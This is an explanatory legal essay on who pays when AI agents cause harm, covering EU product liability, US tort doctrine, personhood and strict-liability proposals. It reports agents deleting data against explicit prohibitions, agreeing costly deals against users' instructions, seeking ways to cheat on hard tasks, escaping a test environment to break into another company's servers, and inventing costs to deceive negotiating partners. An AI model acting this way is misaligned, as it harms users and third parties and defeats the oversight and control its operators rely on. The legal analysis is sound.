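Utah adopted a narrower rule in 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. A California bill, SB 813, would have helped defendants instead, by having courts presume that a developer was not liable for harm from an AI system certified by an approved private body. A plaintiff could have rebutted the presumption. The bill was still in committee in June 2025.

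### Air Canada's chatbot

The airline in the Senate's example was Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on its website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot suggested he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount later. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt claimed $880, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*.

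Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it found "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute that description of the chatbot to the airline, but the passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that it was the tribunal's.

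The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would have been weak even if a person had given the advice, since employers are normally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide what kind of thing a chatbot is.

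The law firm Lerners explains that the tribunal found Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had carelessly given him misleading information, and had caused him a loss because he relied on it. Since this finding depended on carelessness, the tribunal did not impose strict liability either. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including fees.

*Moffatt* is useful against a company that lets an AI agent speak to its customers, but less useful to a victim like Hugging Face, which had not relied on anything OpenAI's agents told it. The decision also does not bind American courts.

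### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Air Canada lost easily because it could have checked what its chatbot told customers. A more serious argument for the autonomy defence is that no one can control some machines. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what such machines do.

Matthias begins by tying responsibility to control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, because they knew how candles behave. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. An instruction manual similarly gives the user control over a machine by telling them what to expect from it.

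No manual can fully describe how a machine that learns while it works will behave. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did not choose it. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it must find a way to handle harm for which nobody can fairly take responsibility.

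Most AI agents today do not retrain their models as they work, but Matthias's argument still applies because nobody can predict every action they will take. The argument has two weaknesses as an account of legal liability. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, although the law often holds people liable for things they could not control. He also dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out a particular error. But a lift company that knows its lifts sometimes strand people can install an override button, even if it cannot predict who will need it. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning.

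In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) gives the strongest reply, that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to walk away and say the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against.

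Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened if either the software or the tyres had been different. Carol and Dan must each answer for it, and neither can use the other's involvement as a reason to refuse. The same would be true of the companies behind an AI agent.

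This is a convincing answer to the moral problem, but it does not ensure that the victim is compensated. Kiener separates the duty to answer from strict liability, and allows people to avoid blame and compensation by showing that they took proper care. If everyone involved shows this, the victim receives explanations but no money. Section 1714.46 allows the same result.

Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". The contracts that limited PocketOS's claims against its suppliers partly support his view.

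### Making the AI a legal person

A legal person, such as a company, can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. AI is not a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question treats AI systems as objects. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", but the proposal failed.

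Supporters of giving AI legal personhood often point to companies, or to proposals to give legal rights to trees and rivers. *Tool or Colleague?*, which opposes AI personhood, notes that the case for trees also relied on the example of companies. But a company acts through people, whom courts can hold liable for their own wrongs, and an AI agent with the same status might act without any such person.

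The best practical argument for AI personhood is that it could give victims something to claim against when they cannot find a person to sue. Shambaugh, a software maintainer, did not know who ran the AI agent that attacked him in a blog post. If every agent had to be registered and hold $50,000, he could have claimed against the agent's money without identifying its operator.

Roman law had a comparable arrangement. An enslaved person could not own property but could manage a fund called a *peculium* and do business with it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that if the master had ordered a deal, the other party could claim the full amount from him. Otherwise, the claim was limited to the value of the fund.

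This rule would clearly resolve the Davos dispute, in which an agent accepted a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs against the instructions of its user, Heyneman. If Heyneman had given the agent a fund of 500 francs, the organisers could have claimed 500 francs. They would have received the full price only if he had ordered the deal.

But the comparison with Roman slavery is a poor argument for AI personhood, because the Romans made the master pay and did not treat the slave as a person. The slaves were human beings who deserved their freedom, so the comparison is useful only as a rule about money. A fund suits business partners, who can ask how much it holds before they agree to anything, but Hugging Face had no chance to ask before OpenAI's agents broke in. For wrongs such as theft, Roman masters had to pay the damages or hand over the slave, but handing over one copy of an AI model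 would cost a developer almost nothing.

### Why personhood could protect companies

The most serious objection is that a company could use the AI to avoid liability. If PocketOS lost $100,000 and could claim only from an agent that held $5,000, it could not recover the other $95,000. Companies would have an incentive to give dangerous agents as little money as possible. A fund that victims could claim from in addition to suing the people responsible would avoid this problem, but it would not require the AI to be a legal person.

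*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) adds that nobody can punish or shame an AI. Giving an AI money to pay fines or claims would not help much, because a developer or deployer would have to supply the money, and the law could make them liable directly.

It is also unclear what would count as one legal person. The roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board during OpenAI's tests could be counted as 1,200 persons, one person or something in between. A developer could delete an agent that owed money and start an identical one that owed nothing.

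Some states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2022 Idaho law, under which AI "shall not be granted personhood", and a similar 2024 Utah law. North Dakota's legal definition of a person has also excluded AI since 2023. These laws would stop a defendant from arguing that the AI was a legal person and should be sued instead, but they do not decide which human or company should pay.

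They may also leave open another way to avoid liability. Gervais and Nay write that in several states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person even though the AI is not, and its owners normally don't have to pay its debts. Someone could put a risky agent in charge of a company with very little money. Courts sometimes make owners who abuse a company this way pay its debts, but the victim would have to prove the abuse.

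Alexander and colleagues argue that personhood may make sense for some future systems, because treating human-like machines as objects could make the law incoherent. Their examples include people who want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. Even if they are right, the law could let a machine inherit money and still make its maker the defendant when the machine causes damage.

### Gervais and Nay's alternative

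Gervais and Nay would leave the AI's legal status unchanged and attribute its conduct to people. They observe that judges infer intent from behaviour and attribute it even to companies, which have no minds. In the same way, a court could treat an AI agent's act as intentional for one legal purpose, such as a contract claim, without doing so in a criminal trial. Developers, deployers and users would then be responsible according to what each controlled.

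They propose five factors for deciding when to do this. They wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, but the factors would apply to it roughly as follows:

| Factor | Question for the court | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | How far did the system go beyond what people directed? | Very far, since nobody chose the target |
| Goal persistence | Did it work around obstacles to reach a goal? | Yes, they looked for a way to cheat when tasks were too hard |
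| Inducement of reliance | Did its design lead people to trust it? | No, Hugging Face had not relied on them |
| Opacity | Is its behaviour hard to explain or reconstruct? | Only partly, because logs and written reasoning survive |
| Deployment context | Was the setting dangerous, or were the users vulnerable? | Yes, it was a hacking test with weaker safeguards |

Three factors clearly favour treating the break-in as intentional. But Gervais and Nay do not say how many factors are enough or how much each should count, so two judges could reach opposite results on the same facts. The factors also do not show how to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Jones Walker support the approach but caution that the factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

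Mukherjee and Chang's rival proposal stays closer to human fault. They would use an AI's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for care, then map how each person's choices contributed to the harm. This would help more with dividing a loss, but it would probably require expensive expert evidence.

Neither method adds much where a victim can already prove negligence. Gervais and Nay's approach would be most useful for wrongs that depend on intent or knowledge, such as fraud. In one of their experiments, AI agents negotiated 100 contracts, and they invented budget limits and costs to get better terms, although nothing in their instructions told them to. (Claude Code designed and ran the experiments with little human direction, so the results deserve an independent check.)

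Suppose a car dealer's AI agent tells a buyer that someone else has offered £9,000, and the buyer pays £9,500. The other offer doesn't exist, but nobody at the dealership knows the agent lied. Under the usual rules, the buyer would struggle to prove fraud because no person knowingly deceived anyone. Gervais and Nay would let the court treat the lie as intentional and attribute it to the dealer. The same should apply even if the dealer had told the agent never to lie, because the dealer chose to let it bargain and kept the extra money.

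## The European Union's product liability rules for software

Under product liability, an AI agent's intent does not matter, because the victim only has to show that a defective product caused the damage. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, lets people in the European Union make such claims over software from 9 December 2026. It could help private individuals whose agents disobey them, but it excludes claims by businesses, which suffered much of the damage in the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

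### When the rules apply

The directive covers products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026". The original wording was "after 9 December". Because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed the date.

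An agent that was already on sale in the EU before then normally stays under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But companies update agents often, and a substantial modification makes the agent a new product from the moment of the change. A modification is usually substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and creates or increases a danger. An update that lets a writing assistant delete files would probably qualify, while a bug fix would not. The PocketOS deletion and the July break-ins happened too early for the new rules to apply in any case.

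A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), so at least four of the 27 member states have finished. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament for consultation in October, but by 4 December there was still no government bill to vote on.

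The delay matters to victims because a private person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must read the old national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If they cannot, the victim may have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

### Who may sue, and whom

The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, meaning human beings. The victim need not have bought the product, so a neighbour or passer-by can claim. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim, and a consumer group can sue on behalf of many people.

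Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already made this distinction in *Krone* (2021), where a newspaper printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's bad advice may raise the same difficulty, but an agent that deletes files does not, because the harm comes from what the software does rather than what somebody reads.

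The directive excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who write an agent program and give it away are therefore not liable under it. A company that builds their program into a paid product is liable for the program's defects.

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. For most AI agents, that is the application maker. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company that puts its brand on an agent is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The developer of the underlying model makes a component, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The victim can then claim the whole sum from either company, and the two divide it between themselves. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from an importer or the manufacturer's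 authorised representative, but there may be neither if the agent was downloaded directly from an American company.

A deployer does not become a manufacturer just by using an agent. For example, a hotel that buys an agent to run its heating is only a user. But if the hotel develops and uses its own agent, it is the manufacturer. If that agent injures a guest, the guest can claim compensation from the hotel without proving that it was careless.

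### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not of an individual buyer. Because the test concerns safety rather than usefulness, an agent that books the wrong hotel is probably not defective.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, how people can be expected to use it, and its ability to keep learning or gain new features after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's view that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does.

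Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product by the safety people could expect when it first went on sale. The new directive extends that assessment for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product, which includes being able to supply updates. A company that runs an agent in the cloud can update it throughout its life. If reports of a dangerous fault accumulate for a year after launch and the company does nothing, a court can judge the agent by the safety people were entitled to expect at the end of that year. A product is not defective merely because a better one appears later.

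### Whether disobedience alone is a defect

If a user types "never delete anything" and the agent deletes a folder, the user's lawyer could argue that disobeying the instruction is enough to make the agent defective. Most people can control an agent only by telling it what to do, so an agent that ignores a clear prohibition is like a car whose brakes sometimes fail to respond. A warning that AI can make mistakes would not protect the manufacturer, because under the directive's recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

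The manufacturer could reply that the legal test is whether the product is safe, not whether it obeys. An agent that uses American spelling after its user has forbidden it endangers nothing, and one that refuses an order to switch off a carbon monoxide alarm is safer for disobeying. The manufacturer could also point to experiments such as Uppala's, in which every model given a written ban sometimes broke it. If each failure proved a defect, nearly every agent on sale might be defective, and the defect requirement would no longer separate good products from bad ones.

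Disobedience alone should not be enough to prove a defect, as the manufacturer argues, but this argument will rarely help it when an agent has destroyed something, because the defect is then easier to find in the product as a whole. An agent that can delete a person's files without asking first or offering a way to undo it lacks a safeguard that people may reasonably expect. The prohibition strengthens the claim because it shows that the user did not want the deletion. A court that takes this approach does not have to work out why the model generated the command. It may find the application maker liable but not the model's developer if the model failed no more often than the developer had led application makers to expect.

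One ruling could affect many users, because a court may treat a product as defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice applied this idea to pacemakers in 2015. It should be even easier to apply to software, since every copy of a version contains the same code. However, a manufacturer would answer that users give their agents different instructions and permissions.

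### Which damage counts

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. The destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes" is a new category, and the one that matters most for AI agents.

Under the recitals, compensation for lost data includes the cost of recovering it. If the victim can restore everything from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not support a claim by themselves.

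The rules oddly protect data less than physical property when the owner uses it for both work and private life. An owner can claim for a laptop used for both if an agent ruins it, but not for files used for both if the agent erases them, because any professional use excludes data. The recitals justify this exclusion by the risk of too many lawsuits, which explains why lawmakers limited claims but not why they set a stricter limit for files than for laptops.

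### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That would be hard for someone who cannot see how an agent works, so the directive helps claimants in two ways.

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If an agent acted against its instructions, this evidence could include the log of its actions, the application maker's hidden instructions and the results of tests for unwanted deletions. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but it can require the manufacturer to present technical material in a form that is easy to understand. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies that messages to and from their in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so an internal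 memo about a known fault could reach the claimant.

Second, the court must presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations, unless the manufacturer disproves it:

| What the court presumes | When | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The manufacturer does not disclose evidence as ordered | It withholds the log of the session |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The law required the agent to keep logs as a safety measure, and it kept none |
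| Defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | An agent asked to rename files wipes the disk |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | An agent can delete without confirmation, and files disappear |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or link is likely | Only the model's inner workings could explain the act |

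The last presumption could decide many AI cases. According to the recitals, a claimant can show excessive difficulty without explaining an AI system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The request is reasonable because judges could interpret "excessive" differently, and Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding version. But a claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, so manufacturers are not liable merely because an AI system is hard to understand.

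### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use that defence when the defect comes from software under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The developer of a model can defend itself by proving that the application's design caused the defect.

The most disputed defence concerns risks unknown to science. The manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, a period that lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the software. The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant, so published experiments on agents that disobey instructions would count against a company even if it had never read them.

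A manufacturer could still argue that researchers know agents sometimes disobey but cannot tell in advance which command will go wrong. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 1995, in a case where a mineral-water bottle with an undetected crack had exploded. It held that the defence covers dangers that science has not yet recognised, but not a known danger that the manufacturer cannot find in a particular bottle. By the same reasoning, the defence should fail when an agent wipes a disk. It might succeed when an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody has yet imagined. Member states can also restrict the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether.

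The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else helped cause the damage. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and a defective agent follows them, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the liability, but a contract cannot. This is a major difference from the rules that would govern most claims by PocketOS.

### Family photographs and a customer database

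Lena, a private individual in Munich, subscribes in January 2027 to a newly launched agent that organises files. She asks it to sort her family photographs and tells it not to delete any. The agent classifies 6,000 of them as duplicates and permanently deletes them, although many were the only copies. A data-recovery company charges her €1,400 and retrieves most of them. The agent's terms of use limit compensation to €60.

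A furniture shop that operates as a company uses the same agent to tidy its customer database, with the same prohibition. The agent erases the database. Rebuilding it costs €15,000, and the shop estimates it lost another €65,000 in sales.

| Step | Lena | The furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| May the claimant sue? | Yes, she is a natural person | No, it is a company |
| Is there a defective product? | Probably, since it could erase files without asking | Probably, for the same reason |
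| Does the lost data count? | Yes, it was private | No, it was professional |
| Does lost income count? | She lost none | No, because no covered damage caused it |
| Does the limit in the terms apply? | No | Possibly, in a claim under other rules |
| Compensation under the directive | Up to €1,400 | Nothing |

Lena's claim may succeed, but it is not worth much. If the court found her 20% to blame because she kept no backup, she would receive €1,120. The photographs she never recovered had no market price, and the directive leaves compensation for distress to national law. German courts rarely award it for lost possessions. French courts are more generous, and in 1962 France's highest civil court allowed the owner of a racehorse called Lunus compensation for the distress of losing it. For most people the sum would not justify a lawsuit, so a group action by a consumer organisation is more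 realistic.

Her claim would also fail if she had sold prints of the photographs, because they would then be professional data. The shop's owner would have the same problem even if the business were not a company. A sole trader is a natural person and may sue, but the database would still be professional data.

Excluding large businesses makes sense because they can negotiate contracts and insure their data. Excluding a small shop is harder to defend, since its owner has no more power than Lena to change an agent's terms of use.

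### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims who had to prove fault. It would have applied to businesses as well as individuals, and to every kind of damage that national law already compensated.

Its main tool was a presumption about causation. If a claimant proved that the defendant broke a duty of care, that this breach probably influenced the AI system's conduct, and that the conduct caused the damage, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the conduct. For AI systems outside the EU's "high-risk" category, which would include most coding and office agents, the presumption would have applied only if the judge found the link between breach and conduct excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems.

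The furniture shop would have gained little from the proposal. It would still have had to prove that somebody was careless, and the proposal would not have cancelled the limits in its contract. The proposal would have been more useful to a company without a contract, such as one whose systems another company's agent had broken into.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal for AI liability rules because it foresaw no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. The agent incidents of 2026 reopened the argument. In an October debate in the European Parliament, the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers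 testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them, but it gives an injured person no right to damages. Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap, because a manufacturer is not liable under the product rules if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service. A developer would probably use this defence for a model that escaped from an internal test. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, also notes that the incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm before commercial release.

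### What national law still covers

The product directive does not stop victims from bringing other claims under national law. They can sue for breach of contract, or for carelessness by a deployer, a developer running a test or anyone else the directive does not cover. They must usually prove fault without the directive's presumptions.

The furniture shop's prospects would depend on the country. French law makes people pay for damage caused by their fault and has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss. The main German rule protects listed interests, such as health and property, so the shop would have to argue that erasing its database damaged its property. In 1995, an appeal court in Karlsruhe accepted such an argument about data on a hard disk, but a company whose data is on someone else's servers may not own anything physical. If German law governed the contract, the shop would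 also benefit from a rule that standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

### How American courts have treated AI software

The United States has no equivalent law, so its courts decide case by case whether software is a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Rodgers v. Christie* that an algorithm for assessing whether defendants should stay in jail before trial was not a product under New Jersey's product liability law.

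In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by contrast, a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, but not ideas or expressions within it. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots, which play fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defective because it did not properly check users' ages. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of her claims continue, including one that Google had supplied a component.

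This distinction resembles the one between software and information in the EU directive. It should favour victims of AI agents, because deleting a file is not an expression of ideas. But *Garcia* is only an early ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review it.

American product liability generally excludes pure economic loss too, so the furniture shop would probably do no better in the United States. Lena would do worse, because in most American states she would first have to persuade a court that losing her photographs was damage to property, whereas the EU directive expressly counts their deletion as damage.

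## Proposals for liability without fault and compulsory insurance

Victims not protected by the EU's product rules, such as a business that loses its data, usually have to prove that somebody was careless. That is hard when an AI company holds the evidence, and impossible when everyone took reasonable care. Some scholars and legislators therefore propose strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain kinds of harm however careful they were. Some would also require developers to buy insurance.

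### Reservoirs, tigers and dynamite

In the 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, had contractors build a reservoir. Its water burst into old mine shafts underneath and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule that developed from this case, people who keep something dangerous on land for an unusual purpose must pay if it escapes and causes damage.

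An agent that leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers is a lot like the water that escaped in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Rylands had to pay even though his contractors had made the mistakes, so under a similar rule Meta could not avoid liability by blaming Irregular, which supplied its test environment. But English courts treat the *Rylands* rule as protection for people with rights in land, and in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) the House of Lords confined it to extraordinary and unusual uses of land. A court would have to extend the rule considerably to cover data on Hugging Face's servers.

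Liability for AI agents can also be compared with liability for animals. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for a bite, however strong the cage was. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites an American rule that makes the owner of a domestic animal strictly liable only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that it was abnormally dangerous. A similar rule for AI would require proof of carelessness the first time a developer's agents escaped, but not after that. OpenAI learned on 5 July 2026 that its agents had taken control of an internal service, so under that rule it would have been strictly liable for the break-in at Hugging Face a week later.

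American courts also apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) as abnormally dangerous.

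This fits developers better than deployers, since few companies train frontier models but many people use them. The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. Shutting down a power grid could meet it, but deleting a database probably would not.

### What Weil thinks negligence misses

Courts usually ask narrow questions in negligence cases. If a driver runs someone over in a large SUV, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big vehicle or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all.

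Nobody yet knows how to make AI agents reliably safe. Under a fault-based rule, a developer could therefore follow the best current practice, know that it was inadequate and still avoid liability. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to delay releasing the agent.

Proving negligence is another problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues that victims cannot do so when the important decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this argument, because nearly everything known about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. But courts can order companies to hand over evidence, so proof would be possible but expensive.

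Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because the harm from an actual catastrophe may be too large for anyone to pay for. If a disaster would bankrupt a developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer would pay nothing more for one ten times worse. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. The company would compensate those who suffered side effects and also pay for the larger risk that the system's conduct had revealed.

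Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each near miss would make the developer pay for the whole risk. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the added damages would have to be $100 billion each, more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that governments might then have to require approval before models are released, as they do with drugs.

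The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but American courts could not easily award such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, punitive damages would usually have to stay below $20 million. Courts also normally require malice or something close to it, and they would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been.

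*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects the view of three other scholars that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI. Developers know much more than regulators about what their models can do, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Although this is a good argument for having liability, it only weakly supports relying on liability where a single disaster could come without warning.

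### The case for negligence

Herbosch offers some of the best arguments for negligence liability but favours it only for deployers. He starts from the view that AI is less exceptional than many scholars assume, because people can foresee the general kinds of harm an agent may cause.

A negligence rule also leaves victims a reason to protect themselves. Under pure strict liability, a company that expected full compensation for lost data would have less reason to keep backups. Because the duty of care in negligence depends on what a person knew, courts can expect more from a hospital that received clear warnings about a diagnostic tool than from a passenger in a self-driving car.

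American judges have used similar reasoning to limit strict liability. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway wanted a chemical company to pay for a toxic leak from a tank car without having to prove carelessness. The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Ordinary care, such as a confirmation step, would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion too.

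In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. He adds that negligence claims can still push companies towards better controls, as they have in computer security.

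Proving carelessness may also be easier than Weil suggests. Anat Lior told Axios that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge may not need to know how its software works. Courts have reasoned this way since at least *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by and the court inferred carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of windows without it.

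It is hard to infer fault from an AI agent's disobedience, because agents sometimes disobey even when everyone has taken care. The inference is stronger when an agent, without asking anyone, does something drastic and irreversible, such as wiping a customer's database.

Despite these points, Herbosch concludes that developers should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause, with two exceptions. One is harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice. The other is harm from AI that greatly benefits society in ways its developer cannot charge for, such as by reducing road accidents. For such AI, Herbosch would spread part of the loss across society through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. Deployers would remain liable only for negligence, but a well-informed deployer of a simple tool would face a standard close to strict liability.

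### A confirmation step that costs $50,000

Suppose a company's agent manages records for other firms. Each year it has a 2% chance of deleting them and causing a $10 million loss, for which the law allows compensation. A confirmation step that costs $50,000 a year would remove this danger.

The average yearly loss without the step is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. In negligence cases, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the average loss it would prevent, a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The step costs $50,000 a year, which is less than $200,000, so reasonable care requires it. Strict liability doesn't require the step, but the company would add it anyway to save an average of $150,000 a year. Both rules therefore lead to the same precaution. Strict liability mainly helps the victims, who would not have to prove that the step was missing.

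A 0.5% yearly chance of another $10 million loss that no known precaution would prevent would add an average of $50,000 a year in losses. Victims would bear this cost under negligence, because a company with the confirmation step has done everything it reasonably could, but the company would bear it under strict liability.

That difference can determine whether the company uses the agent at all, which is Weil's point about the SUV. If the agent earns $90,000 a year before these costs, then under negligence the company pays for the step and keeps $40,000, even though the agent costs other people $50,000. Under strict liability the company would lose $10,000 a year, so it would switch the agent off.

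Finally, suppose the company has only $1 million. Even under strict liability, it cannot lose more than that, so the 2% risk costs it an average of $20,000 a year, and spending $50,000 to prevent the damage no longer makes financial sense.

| Company's position when the $10 million loss occurs | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay, and it left out the step | It pays $10 million if the victims prove carelessness | It pays $10 million |
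| It can pay, and it took every known precaution | It pays nothing | It pays $10 million |
| It has $1 million, and it left out the step | It pays at most $1 million | It pays at most $1 million |
| It has $1 million and a $10 million policy, and it took every known precaution | The insurer pays nothing | The insurer pays $10 million |

Compulsory insurance restores a company's incentive to take a precaution, provided the insurer checks whether the company has taken it. Under strict liability, a $10 million policy would cost about $250,000 a year without the precaution and $50,000 with it, before the insurer's own costs and profit. Spending $50,000 on the precaution would then save the company $200,000 in premiums.

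### State bills and a model law

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Weil has worked with legislators in Rhode Island and New York. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's bill H 8052, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), courts would ask whether a person who did what the AI did would have committed negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime. If so, the developer would have to pay, however careful it had been.

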